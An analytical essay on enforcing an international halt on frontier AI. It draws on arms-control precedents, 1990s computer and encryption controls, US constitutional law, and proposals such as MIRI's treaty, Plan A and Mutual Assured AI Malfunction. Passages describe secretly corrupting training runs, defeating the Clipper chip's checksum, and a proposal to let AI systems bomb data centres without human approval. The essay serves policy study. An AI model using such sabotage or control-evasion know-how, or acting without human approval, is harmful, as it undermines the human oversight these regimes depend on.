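The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best example of inspectors working inside a large civilian industry. It has 193 parties and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention bans the use of any poisonous chemical as a weapon and sorts the chemicals that need routine checks into three lists, called schedules.

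| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or defence |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas or used in inks | Small | Companies declare it above low thresholds and admit inspectors |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Large | Companies declare it above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors visit some of the larger plants |

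The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for AI because most chemical plants never see an inspector, and the rules get stricter as a chemical's civilian value falls. Companies accepted it partly because the inspections have a narrow purpose and the treaty protects their trade secrets. By July 2023, member countries had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But nobody can yet sort AI models into schedules as confidently as chemists can identify sarin, and FLOP thresholds are a crude substitute.

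The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, though no government has ever done so. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Under MIRI's agreement, by contrast, the United States or China could block an inspection by withholding consent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, falls between the two and would require a majority vote to approve each challenge.

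No government has used even the stronger rule. A government that demands an inspection has to accuse another publicly, may reveal how it got its information, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but it would probably be more credible if inspectors made short-notice visits routinely, so that a visit wasn't an accusation.

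Inspectors achieved a lot in Syria but also missed a lot. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. Within about a year, an international operation had removed and destroyed nearly all of the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared. But investigators found that government forces used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine on several towns. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but it isn't on any of the convention's schedules because it is needed to clean drinking water. President Assad had declared 27 sites. After his government fell in December 2024, the OPCW raised its estimate of the number of suspect sites to more than 100.

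Controls on H100s would leave gaming cards available, much as chemical weapons controls left chlorine available. Both are less effective than the controlled alternatives. Chlorine was still enough to kill civilians, but gaming cards mostly aren't yet enough to train a frontier model.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectorate. Members promise not to develop or keep biological weapons and can complain to the Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes.

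The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, and at about the same time began expanding its own weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height, the programme employed about 60,000 people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

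The Soviet example weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. The Soviet Union kept a group far larger than the teams behind GPT-4 or Gemini quiet for about fifteen years because it controlled travel, jobs and the press. Employees of an American lab would find it much easier to speak out, so an agreement that depended on whistleblowers would be more likely to expose American cheating than cheating by a closed state.

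In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories at risk. The first argument has some force, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same tanks, and someone who destroys a stock of bacteria can regrow it from a single vial. But the Soviet programme had so many sites and staff, and so much equipment, that routine visits might well have uncovered it.

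Arms control has been much more successful with nuclear plants than with pathogens. Controlling AI before training is like controlling nuclear plants, while controlling a finished model's weights is closer to controlling a pathogen.

### Chips and uranium

Uranium is the usual comparison for AI chips. It holds in some ways and fails in others.

| | Uranium | AI chips | Which is easier to control? |
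|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common, but only about a dozen countries can enrich it | Very few plants make advanced chips, and one company makes the key machines | Chips |
| Amount needed | 25 kg of uranium-235, about the size of a large grapefruit, for one bomb | Thousands of chips for a frontier model; sixteen could break MIRI's limit in two years | Chips, at high thresholds |
| Detectability | It is radioactive, and handling it leaves particles that inspectors can test | Big sites use a lot of power; small clusters look like other servers, and past computations may leave no trace | Uranium |
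| Civilian use | Mainly around 440 power reactors | Services and research in nearly every industry | Uranium |
| Owners | Governments, power companies and a few fuel suppliers | A few giant cloud companies, plus thousands of firms and universities | Uranium |
| Civilian and military versions | Most reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb | The same chip can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model | Uranium |
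| Pace of change | The amount needed for a bomb has changed little in decades | The compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year | Uranium |

The supply chain is the strongest argument for controlling chips. A country with uranium ore and competent engineers can eventually build its own centrifuges, as Pakistan and Iran did. No country can currently make the best AI chips entirely on its own. Chips also wear out, whereas half of a stock of plutonium-239 will still be there in 24,000 years. If 5% of the chips in a hidden cluster failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, then after ten years the cluster would have

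0.95^10 ≈ 60%

of its original chips. A government that controls the factories could therefore afford to miss some old hardware, provided that algorithms stood still.

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the hidden cluster becomes more dangerous even as its chips fail. With 95% of the chips surviving each year, what its owner can achieve in a given time is multiplied by 0.95 × 3, or about 2.9, annually. Nuclear inspectors had a fixed target for decades because the physics of uranium doesn't change. AI inspectors would have one only if governments also stopped research on better algorithms. The Atomic Energy Act is a poor precedent for that, since it funded nuclear research and tried to keep the results secret.

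Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which mostly make AI harder to control. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, more of them add little, while AI has no obvious point at which extra capability stops being useful. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, but no AI system has caused comparable destruction. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran nuclear work from the start. They also wrote in 2021 that AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear weapons, which is less true of frontier models today.

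How much these weaknesses matter depends on how many failures the world can survive. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and four of them are outside the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Most people consider the treaty a success anyway, because without it there might be many more nuclear states, and because deterrence has so far kept the existing ones from using their weapons on each other. An AI regime with the same record would also be a success if the main danger were misuse by a large number of countries. But MIRI and others who share its view treat even one superintelligence built outside an AI treaty as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a regime that failed to stop four countries would have failed altogether. To succeed, it would have to work better than nuclear safeguards, with a technology that is mostly harder to inspect.

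## Have governments controlled computers and software before?

Unlike uranium, computers are a consumer product, but governments have tried to control them too. The United States limited exports of fast computers for decades. In the 1990s it also tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad and to ensure that its police could listen to encrypted calls. Communist governments, including Romania's, controlled the machines people used to copy text. The American limits mostly did not last, but Romania's may have worked.

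### The export limit on fast computers

Before the 1990s, the world had only a few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. Washington coordinated its export limits with its allies through a committee called CoCom, and from 1984 with Japan, the other main manufacturer. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, think CoCom had a real effect, because Soviet-bloc technology turned out to be in a woeful state when the bloc collapsed. (Central planning presumably deserves some of the credit.)

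Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, which they calculated from a machine's design without running it. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as one, and an operation on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explained in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that the figure indicated raw speed but not how well a machine would do a particular job.

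The table shows the level above which an exporter needed a licence. From 1996, the figures are for countries such as China and Russia.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for everyone else |
| February 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for everyone else |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

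The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, as officials tried to keep it ahead of ordinary machines. By 2004, a new desktop computer could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. A new Intel chip, the Itanium, reportedly prompted the last increase. A popular server with 32 of these chips scored about 190,000 MTOPS.

Buyers could also link several legal machines into one powerful cluster. A House committee found in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. The Defense Department's science advisers reached a similar conclusion that year and warned that clustering undermined the controls even if officials could still restrict the biggest single machines.

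Enforcement was poor as well. Russia bypassed the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers and installed them at the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, though the computer was later returned. GAO noted that from 1996 exporters had to decide for themselves whether a sale needed a licence, which was hard in China, where a civilian buyer could have military ties.

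In 1997, Congress required officials to inspect exported computers after delivery if they were rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By January 2002, officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Some of the computers were by then too slow to need controlling, and Chinese authorities had refused access to some of the advanced ones.

The limit rose only partly because of technology. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony of 1998 found that countries such as China couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report that GAO criticized the government for basing its increases on what was available, without working out which military uses it most needed to prevent. GAO suggested looking at physical changes to exported computers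 that would stop buyers from upgrading them, an idea similar to today's on-chip mechanisms, but the Commerce and Defense Departments never examined it. So the government could probably have kept a lower limit for a few more years if it had been willing to upset the industry.

By 2001, though, GAO, the Pentagon's science advisers and the think tank CSIS all wanted to scrap MTOPS as a measure. President Clinton wanted to end the controls altogether, but couldn't under the 1997 law. The government changed the unit instead. By 2006, when GAO published *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, the government was measuring computers in "weighted teraflops", or trillions of operations per second on large decimal numbers.

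In the 1990s, officials could relieve the pressure from faster hardware by raising the limit. An AI regulator would face the same pressure but might have to lower the limit just as more of the public's machines were approaching it, because better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed to build dangerous AI.

The computers also mattered less to nuclear weapons than AI chips do to AI. A developer can't train a frontier model without enough chips, but engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Simulating a modern bomb requires secret data from real tests as well as a computer, and few countries have that data. Denying a country fast computers could slow its efforts to improve existing weapons but probably couldn't prevent it from building a first one.

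### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s, it was mainly a tool of spies and armies, and American law treated it as a munition. Americans could make and sell it at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export it, even to put a free program on the internet. That discouraged companies from building strong encryption into products they hoped to sell worldwide.

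In April 1993, the government offered them a way out called the Clipper chip. Companies could export products with strong encryption if they used this chip, to which the government would hold the keys. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

1. Two telephones agreed on a temporary key for their call.
2. Each chip sent a 128-bit packet with its serial number, a copy of the temporary key locked with the chip's own permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum.
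3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it got a packet with a valid checksum.
4. To listen in, the police took the serial number to two agencies that each held half of the permanent key. The two halves together unlocked the temporary key.

The agencies would release their halves only on a court order, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, found the flaw in 1994 while experimenting with a card that the National Security Agency had given him. The receiving chip didn't know the sender's permanent key, so it could check only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has just

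2^16 = 65,536

possible values. Blaze could keep feeding made-up packets to his own chip until it accepted one, and then send that packet with the call. The other telephone would work normally, but the police would get nothing useful. He never had to open the chip, which its makers had hardened against tampering.

Clipper's flaw is a warning for anyone designing an off-switch for AI chips, because engineers can protect the hardware well and still make a mistake in the rules chips use to communicate. A longer checksum would have stopped this particular attack, but the government had kept much of Clipper's design secret, so outsiders couldn't look for the mistake before the chip went on sale.

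New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* calls the discovery "the final death blow" for a plan that privacy groups, engineers and industry already opposed. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed anyway, because a growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for thieves, and because software could by then encrypt a message at almost no cost, whereas Clipper required special hardware. AT&T's Clipper telephone device cost more than $1,000, and no other company ever produced a full product with the chip. Crypto Museum attributes much of Clipper's failure to free programs such as PGP, which anyone could use instead.

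The administration was backing away from Clipper by July 1994. It tried several similar schemes under the name "key recovery", then gave up. By 2000, it had relaxed the export rules so that companies could sell strong encryption to the mass market without a special licence.

The police had warned that this would help criminals, but in 2010 they met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that they could usually get the unscrambled message from the sender's or recipient's computer. Encryption has since become a bigger obstacle because phone makers and messaging apps turned it on by default.

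One of Blaze's two objections is stronger for AI chips, and the other is weaker. A store of keys that could switch off most of the world's AI chips would be an even more tempting target than a store of telephone keys. But developers can't download a free substitute for an H100, so companies would have much more trouble avoiding a chip with government controls built in.

### Romania's typewriters

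Underground writers in the Soviet bloc spread banned texts by copying them and passing them from reader to reader, a practice known as samizdat. Governments responded by controlling the means of copying. A dissertation by three East German secret police officers (Lubas, Eschberger and Ludwig, 1983) lists among their legal tools a 1950 rule on registering printing and duplicating businesses and a 1965 order on printed and copied material.

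Romania went further and registered privately owned typewriters. It first did so in July 1950, to stop anonymous leaflets and insulting letters to officials, according to an unevaluated intelligence report, the CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950). A new decree took effect on 28 April 1983. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported that it required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police, again with the stated purpose of stopping leaflets. A catalogue entry for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) also mentions new restrictions on copying machines.

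Registration was useful to the police because typewriters have individual flaws. A worn or crooked letter leaves the same mark on every page, so an examiner with a sample from each machine can trace a leaflet to its owner. (Tee and Happel's method of recognising AI chips by their manufacturing flaws uses the same principle.) Câmpeanu's *Birth and Death in Romania* (1986) reports that owners had to bring their typewriters to the police every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. According to the Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014), owners also had to explain why they needed a typewriter, and shops didn't sell them.

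The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine fiercely hostile to the regime, reported that the police gave permits to loyal citizens and confiscated other people's machines without payment. It also said that an 84-year-old widow went to jail over her late husband's typewriter, but nobody seems to have confirmed the story.

Samizdat was weaker in Romania than in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this to the country's political police, the most repressive in the bloc, and mentions typewriter registration as one of their methods. There is no good way to separate the effect of the registry from that of informers, phone taps and prison, which would have made even someone with a hidden typewriter afraid to use it.

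Some people wrote and distributed banned texts anyway. Ernő Borbély, a philosophy teacher, started a group around a core of three people and got material from Hungary, Austria and France. The group hoped to send its own writing to Western radio stations that broadcast into Romania. A station could reach listeners across the country with one smuggled copy, and no Romanian registry could control its transmitters. A government that controlled every chip at home would have similar difficulty with model weights trained abroad and put online.

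### Is code protected speech?

If the American government tried to control computing as tightly as Romania controlled typewriters, it would soon be sued. The best-known lawsuit over such controls challenged the encryption rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment.

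In May 1999, an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. But the full appeals court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent. In 2000, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government has more freedom to regulate code than ordinary writing because code also makes machines do things.

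For AI, this suggests that some controls would be easier to defend in court than others. A law on owning chips or running a large training job governs what people do with machines, so a free-speech challenge would probably fail. Limits on publishing model weights would be harder to defend because publishing them shares information, although nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn an idea from them as a programmer can from source code. A ban on publishing research would be the hardest to defend, because a paper describing a better algorithm is plainly speech. MIRI's agreement depends on such a ban, and the old secrecy rules for atomic research offer little legal support for it because courts have hardly tested them.

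The treaty draft published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book lets the agency indefinitely extend its deadline for approving a training run. This sort of open-ended discretion troubled the judges in Bernstein's case, and it could count against a licence if a court decided that the rule restricted speech.

### Searching for chips

The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. The court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In 2015, it counted only four (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

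Declared data centres should therefore be fairly easy to inspect. Congress could make access a condition of a licence, and inspectors could get a routine warrant if an owner objected. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires officials to seek a warrant when an owner refuses entry to international inspectors.

To search a private house for hidden chips, the police would normally need specific evidence of a crime. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that even pointing a heat sensor at a house from the street is a search, so the police couldn't freely scan homes for heat from chips. Factories have less protection. The court has let officials photograph one from the air without a warrant, so satellite searches for large data centres would probably be legal.

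Even when inspectors can enter a building, what they may learn there is a separate question. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would check the chips, how they would keep the information secure, and whether the checks would violate personal privacy or expose trade secrets. They suggest that software on the chip should collect very little, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a run has passed a threshold, and no training data. This would protect users more than developers, who want to keep their weights secret.

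They also expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted its help getting into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute, so the case never settled whether the government could force Apple to cooperate. A law requiring chip makers to build in controls might raise the question again.

### Paying for chips

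Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. It usually owes nothing when it only restricts how owners may use their property, even if they lose a great deal of money. In 1942, for example, the government ordered gold mines to close during the war so that miners would go to more useful work, and the Supreme Court later decided that it owed the owners nothing. When the government took over coal mines during a strike the following year, it had to pay compensation.

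An order to stop training large models would be more like the gold-mine case, while seizing the chips would be more like the coal-mine case. Compensation for four million H100s could approach $120 billion, their price when new. The government could confiscate chips without paying if their owners had used them to break the law.

MIRI's plan to move small clusters into monitored facilities falls in between, because the owners would keep their chips but lose physical possession. Monitoring devices could raise a similar problem. In 1982, the court ruled that a state had taken property by making a landlord accept a small cable-television box on her building. But the court has since said that the government may require access for inspections as a condition of a licence, so a licensing law would probably be legally safer than a standalone order to install equipment.

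### How long will AI chips stay scarce?

AI chips today have more in common with the supercomputers of the 1980s than with anything the United States failed to control later.

| | Fast computers around 2000 | Encryption | AI chips now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make it | Anyone able to link ordinary machines | Any good programmer | A handful of factories |
| Cost of one more | Low and falling | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars |
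| Who had it | Companies, universities and households | Anyone with a computer | Mostly a few large cloud companies |

The advantage is real, but it may not last. At today's speeds, it takes about 96 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards to match sixteen H100s, and 600,000 to match 100,000. Suppose that gaming cards double in speed every two years and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. What a single card can achieve then grows by a factor of

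3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 a year.

| Cluster of H100s today | One gaming card matches it, faster hardware only | With better algorithms too |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 years | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 38 years | 9 years |

These dates are only illustrative. They would be later because gaming cards have little memory, and earlier if AI speeds up research. A government that controlled the factories could also forbid faster gaming cards, which the export officials of the 1990s never tried to do.

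Government control of AI computing power would need to withstand much more commercial pressure than earlier computer export controls faced. In fiscal year 2004, all the licence applications to sell computer equipment, technology and software to China were worth $35 million, though the figure would have been higher if the government hadn't already exempted so many machines. One company, Megaspeed, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips.

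On these assumptions, better algorithms are the main reason chip controls would become less effective. If algorithms stopped improving, chips could remain a useful point of control for decades. But algorithms spread as easily as encryption software did. MIRI would therefore restrict AI research, the part of the regime that American courts would be most likely to strike down.

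## What if a country refused or cheated?

A country that refused to join an international agreement, or joined and cheated, could do as much damage as an American court that blocked a ban on AI research at home. A regime meant to prevent misuse could still work if a few countries did this. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, one country that built it would defeat the restraint of all the others.

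MIRI accepts this and adds that a half-adopted agreement could make things worse, because careful countries would slow down while reckless ones went ahead. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

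A holdout can also cause trouble without building anything dangerous itself. AI researchers could move there, and even a handful would help a lot because so few people can advance the frontier. A member government could use the holdout's territory for secret research. Companies there could undercut competitors bound by the agreement, which would then lobby against it.

MIRI thinks the agreement could still work if some countries didn't join, as long as the members control the advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud companies that rent them out.

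### Denying chips

The members would stop selling AI chips and chip-making machines to outsiders. They would also monitor their own data centres to stop outsiders from renting chips there. The chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out.

This is fairly convincing against a middle-sized country, since no such country could make competitive AI chips by itself. But it assumes that the United States and China, the two countries that would find it hardest to sign, are both members. If China refused, the coalition would face a nuclear power that makes its own AI chips, even if they are worse than Nvidia's. If the United States refused, there would hardly be a coalition, because American companies design most of the chips and own most of the large data centres.

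Barnett (2026), another member of MIRI's team, warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips while they still can. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a problem with smuggled chips in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if Beijing sincerely wanted a deal, it might not know where all the smuggled chips in China were, and then it couldn't prove to Washington that it wasn't hiding them.

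### Rewards and sanctions

MIRI's proposal would give members access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and rich countries would pay most of the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions, visa bans and a ban on selling their AI services to members. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its own large clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence. This is stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but it relies on the departing government to cooperate.

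MIRI gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek forbidden technology. North Korea tested six nuclear bombs between 2006 and 2017 while sanctions against it tightened. Sanctions worked better on Iran, where they helped produce a 2015 agreement limiting its uranium enrichment. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the limits.

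In both cases, whatever effect sanctions had took years. A country with large data centres could break MIRI's training limit within hours. Sanctions might persuade a government to join or deter it from cheating, but they would be far too slow to stop a training run that had already begun.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, three Americans proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly corrupting the training run, then openly attack the power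 supply or the computers, and finally fire missiles at the data centre.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the great powers were already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They mainly advised making the threat clearer and more stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities.

This approach is attractive because rivals don't have to trust each other or agree on rules. But without rules, each government has to judge from outside whether its rival is training a better chatbot or making a bid for dominance, and it may attack too early or wait too long. MIRI's team rated the risk of war in such a future as high. The team's proposed agreement would allow many of the same actions, from cyberattacks to seizing or destroying hardware, but it would at least define a violation beforehand.

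Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. AI developers can restart a training run from its latest checkpoint, so they might lose only a few hours of work in a power cut. They would lose much more if subtle corruption went unnoticed for weeks.

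### What bombing has achieved

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Nobody has yet bombed one to stop a training run, but several governments have bombed nuclear sites.

In June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq lost its easiest route to plutonium, but Saddam Hussein responded by expanding a rather aimless weapons programme and hiding it. By one common estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 over the following decade. Inspectors missed it until after the 1991 Gulf War. Defenders of the raid argue that Iraq might have had a bomb by then if the reactor had been working. Nobody can rule that out, but the raid didn't end the programme and made it harder to detect.

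Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in existence, some of them on a plant inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium in which 60% of the atoms were uranium-235. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, that was enough for about

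440 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10 bombs,

if Iran enriched it a little further. Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, and five months later they still hadn't been able to check where the material was.

Force has worked better elsewhere. Israel destroyed a nearly finished Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. North Korea had helped build the reactor, and Syria couldn't easily build another alone. In 1994, the United States drew up plans to bomb North Korea's own reactor but didn't carry them out, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul.

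A rogue data centre in a middle-sized country would be more like the Syrian reactor. It would be large and hard to bury, and if the coalition controlled the chip factories, the owner couldn't buy replacement chips. But an attack would have to come before the training finished. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett adds that there is no way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, so even a government that gave in might be unable to reassure anyone.

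None of these cases involved an attack on a country that already had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, and both sides know it. The threat of a direct attack is therefore least believable against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

### Plan A's button

Plan A tries to make the destruction of data centres less bloody. It warns that if the deal failed after several years, companies would have far more computing power, so a resumed race would go much faster than today's. It proposes that each country be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal, which would return both to roughly where they started.

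Kokotajlo describes two ways to let each country cut off its rival's computing power. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. Or each country could build its new data centres beside its rival, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could seize the sites in Mongolia and the United States those in Canada. The staff would probably wreck the chips first, but the country that owned them would still lose them.

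Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if nobody pressed the button. On the planners' figures, the world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. They also estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI builds better AI, about five times faster. The process would therefore be

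5 × 5 = 25 times faster in 2033, and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster in 2040.

Cheating that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A government would have to detect it, decide what to do and destroy the hardware within that time.

Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would actually punish a country that cheated. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work by stopping a country from firing first, but in Plan A the same fear would stop a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could punish it only by giving up its own new data centres as well. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. By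 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both fell back on the older chips they had kept in storage.

Barnett is more hopeful about enforcement in general, and argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would probably be worried enough to act against a country that cheated. That may be true of the leaders who sign, but their successors would have to enforce the agreement and might not share that fear. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but governments would have to trust AI with a decision that could lead to war.

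Forethought's other proposed remedy is to freeze the construction of chip factories and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly instead. If that deal collapsed, competitors would need years to build more hardware. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once it exists. Better algorithms would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would.

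### Could a secret project win?

The AI Futures Project also worked out what a government might get away with in secret. In its main example, the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. The project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. At 700 watts each, they would draw

500,000 × 700 W = 350 megawatts

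before cooling, which explains the choice of site.

The planners estimate a roughly 10% chance that such a project would build AI that matches the best human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting the project. They assume that governments find nearly all the other chips (98.5%, according to Astral Codex Ten), which leaves the secret project with about a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading lab had before the deal. They also assume that the project can't use the best legal AIs for its research, because monitors would notice, and that it has to stay hidden for a decade while detection methods improve.

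Some readers found it odd that the secret project would need more than ten years for work that the leading labs could otherwise have finished in about one, especially since Plan A publishes all legal research. The planners answered that progress depends mostly on computing power. But at the speed MIRI assumes, half a million H100s could still perform 10^27 FLOP in 23 days. The 10% figure therefore makes sense only if expert-level AI requires a long series of experiments or far larger training runs. A discovery that greatly reduced either requirement would help the secret project most, because everyone else would have agreed not to use it.

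Kokotajlo's reply to people who find the estimate too low is that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, OpenAI or Anthropic could do it in months with the chips they already have. So the harder AI is to govern, the more frightening the situation is without a deal. This is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't make the deal more likely to work.

The planners are much more worried about the agreement itself. They think there is about a 50% chance that it will dissolve or become significantly weaker by 2040. Astral Codex Ten mentions two precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The Iran deal barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 50% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting thirty years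 would be

0.5^3 = 12.5%.

MIRI's halt might have to last that long. It could be more stable than Plan A, which has to survive enormous economic growth and repeated arguments about the next step. But supporters of a long halt need some reason to expect better odds.

### Disputes too small for the button

Unlike MIRI's agreement, Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. Most disputes would probably be about whether some legal, visible research was too dangerous. One critic asked whether the plan would mean repeated Cuban Missile Crises. The critic also noted that radar can show a president that missiles are coming, whereas a warning about AI would come from experts who disagree with each other. A country that depended less on AI might even trigger the destruction to win an unrelated conflict.

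Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours how he expects such a dispute to go, using the plan's own example of a Chinese company whose AI keeps learning after its release, which might break the usual safety techniques. If the Chinese regulator refuses to intervene, the United States can complain, impose tariffs or threaten to leave China out of the next Olympics. It would destroy the data centres only if it feared something worse than losing its own. More frightening projects are therefore less likely to continue. Kokotajlo wants a country that destroys the other's data centres to suffer a heavy loss itself, since otherwise each country could use the threat to veto anything the other did.

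This is a coherent answer for the extreme cases, where a project that terrifies everyone stops and a harmless one goes ahead. It is harder to apply to a series of moderately risky steps, none of which seems worth wrecking two economies to prevent. Kokotajlo himself describes something close to this, in which a new American president favours faster AI, researchers have made real progress on safety, and the companies say they can now build superintelligence. Other governments doubt it but don't dare to press the button, so the United States goes ahead and everyone hopes it turns out well.

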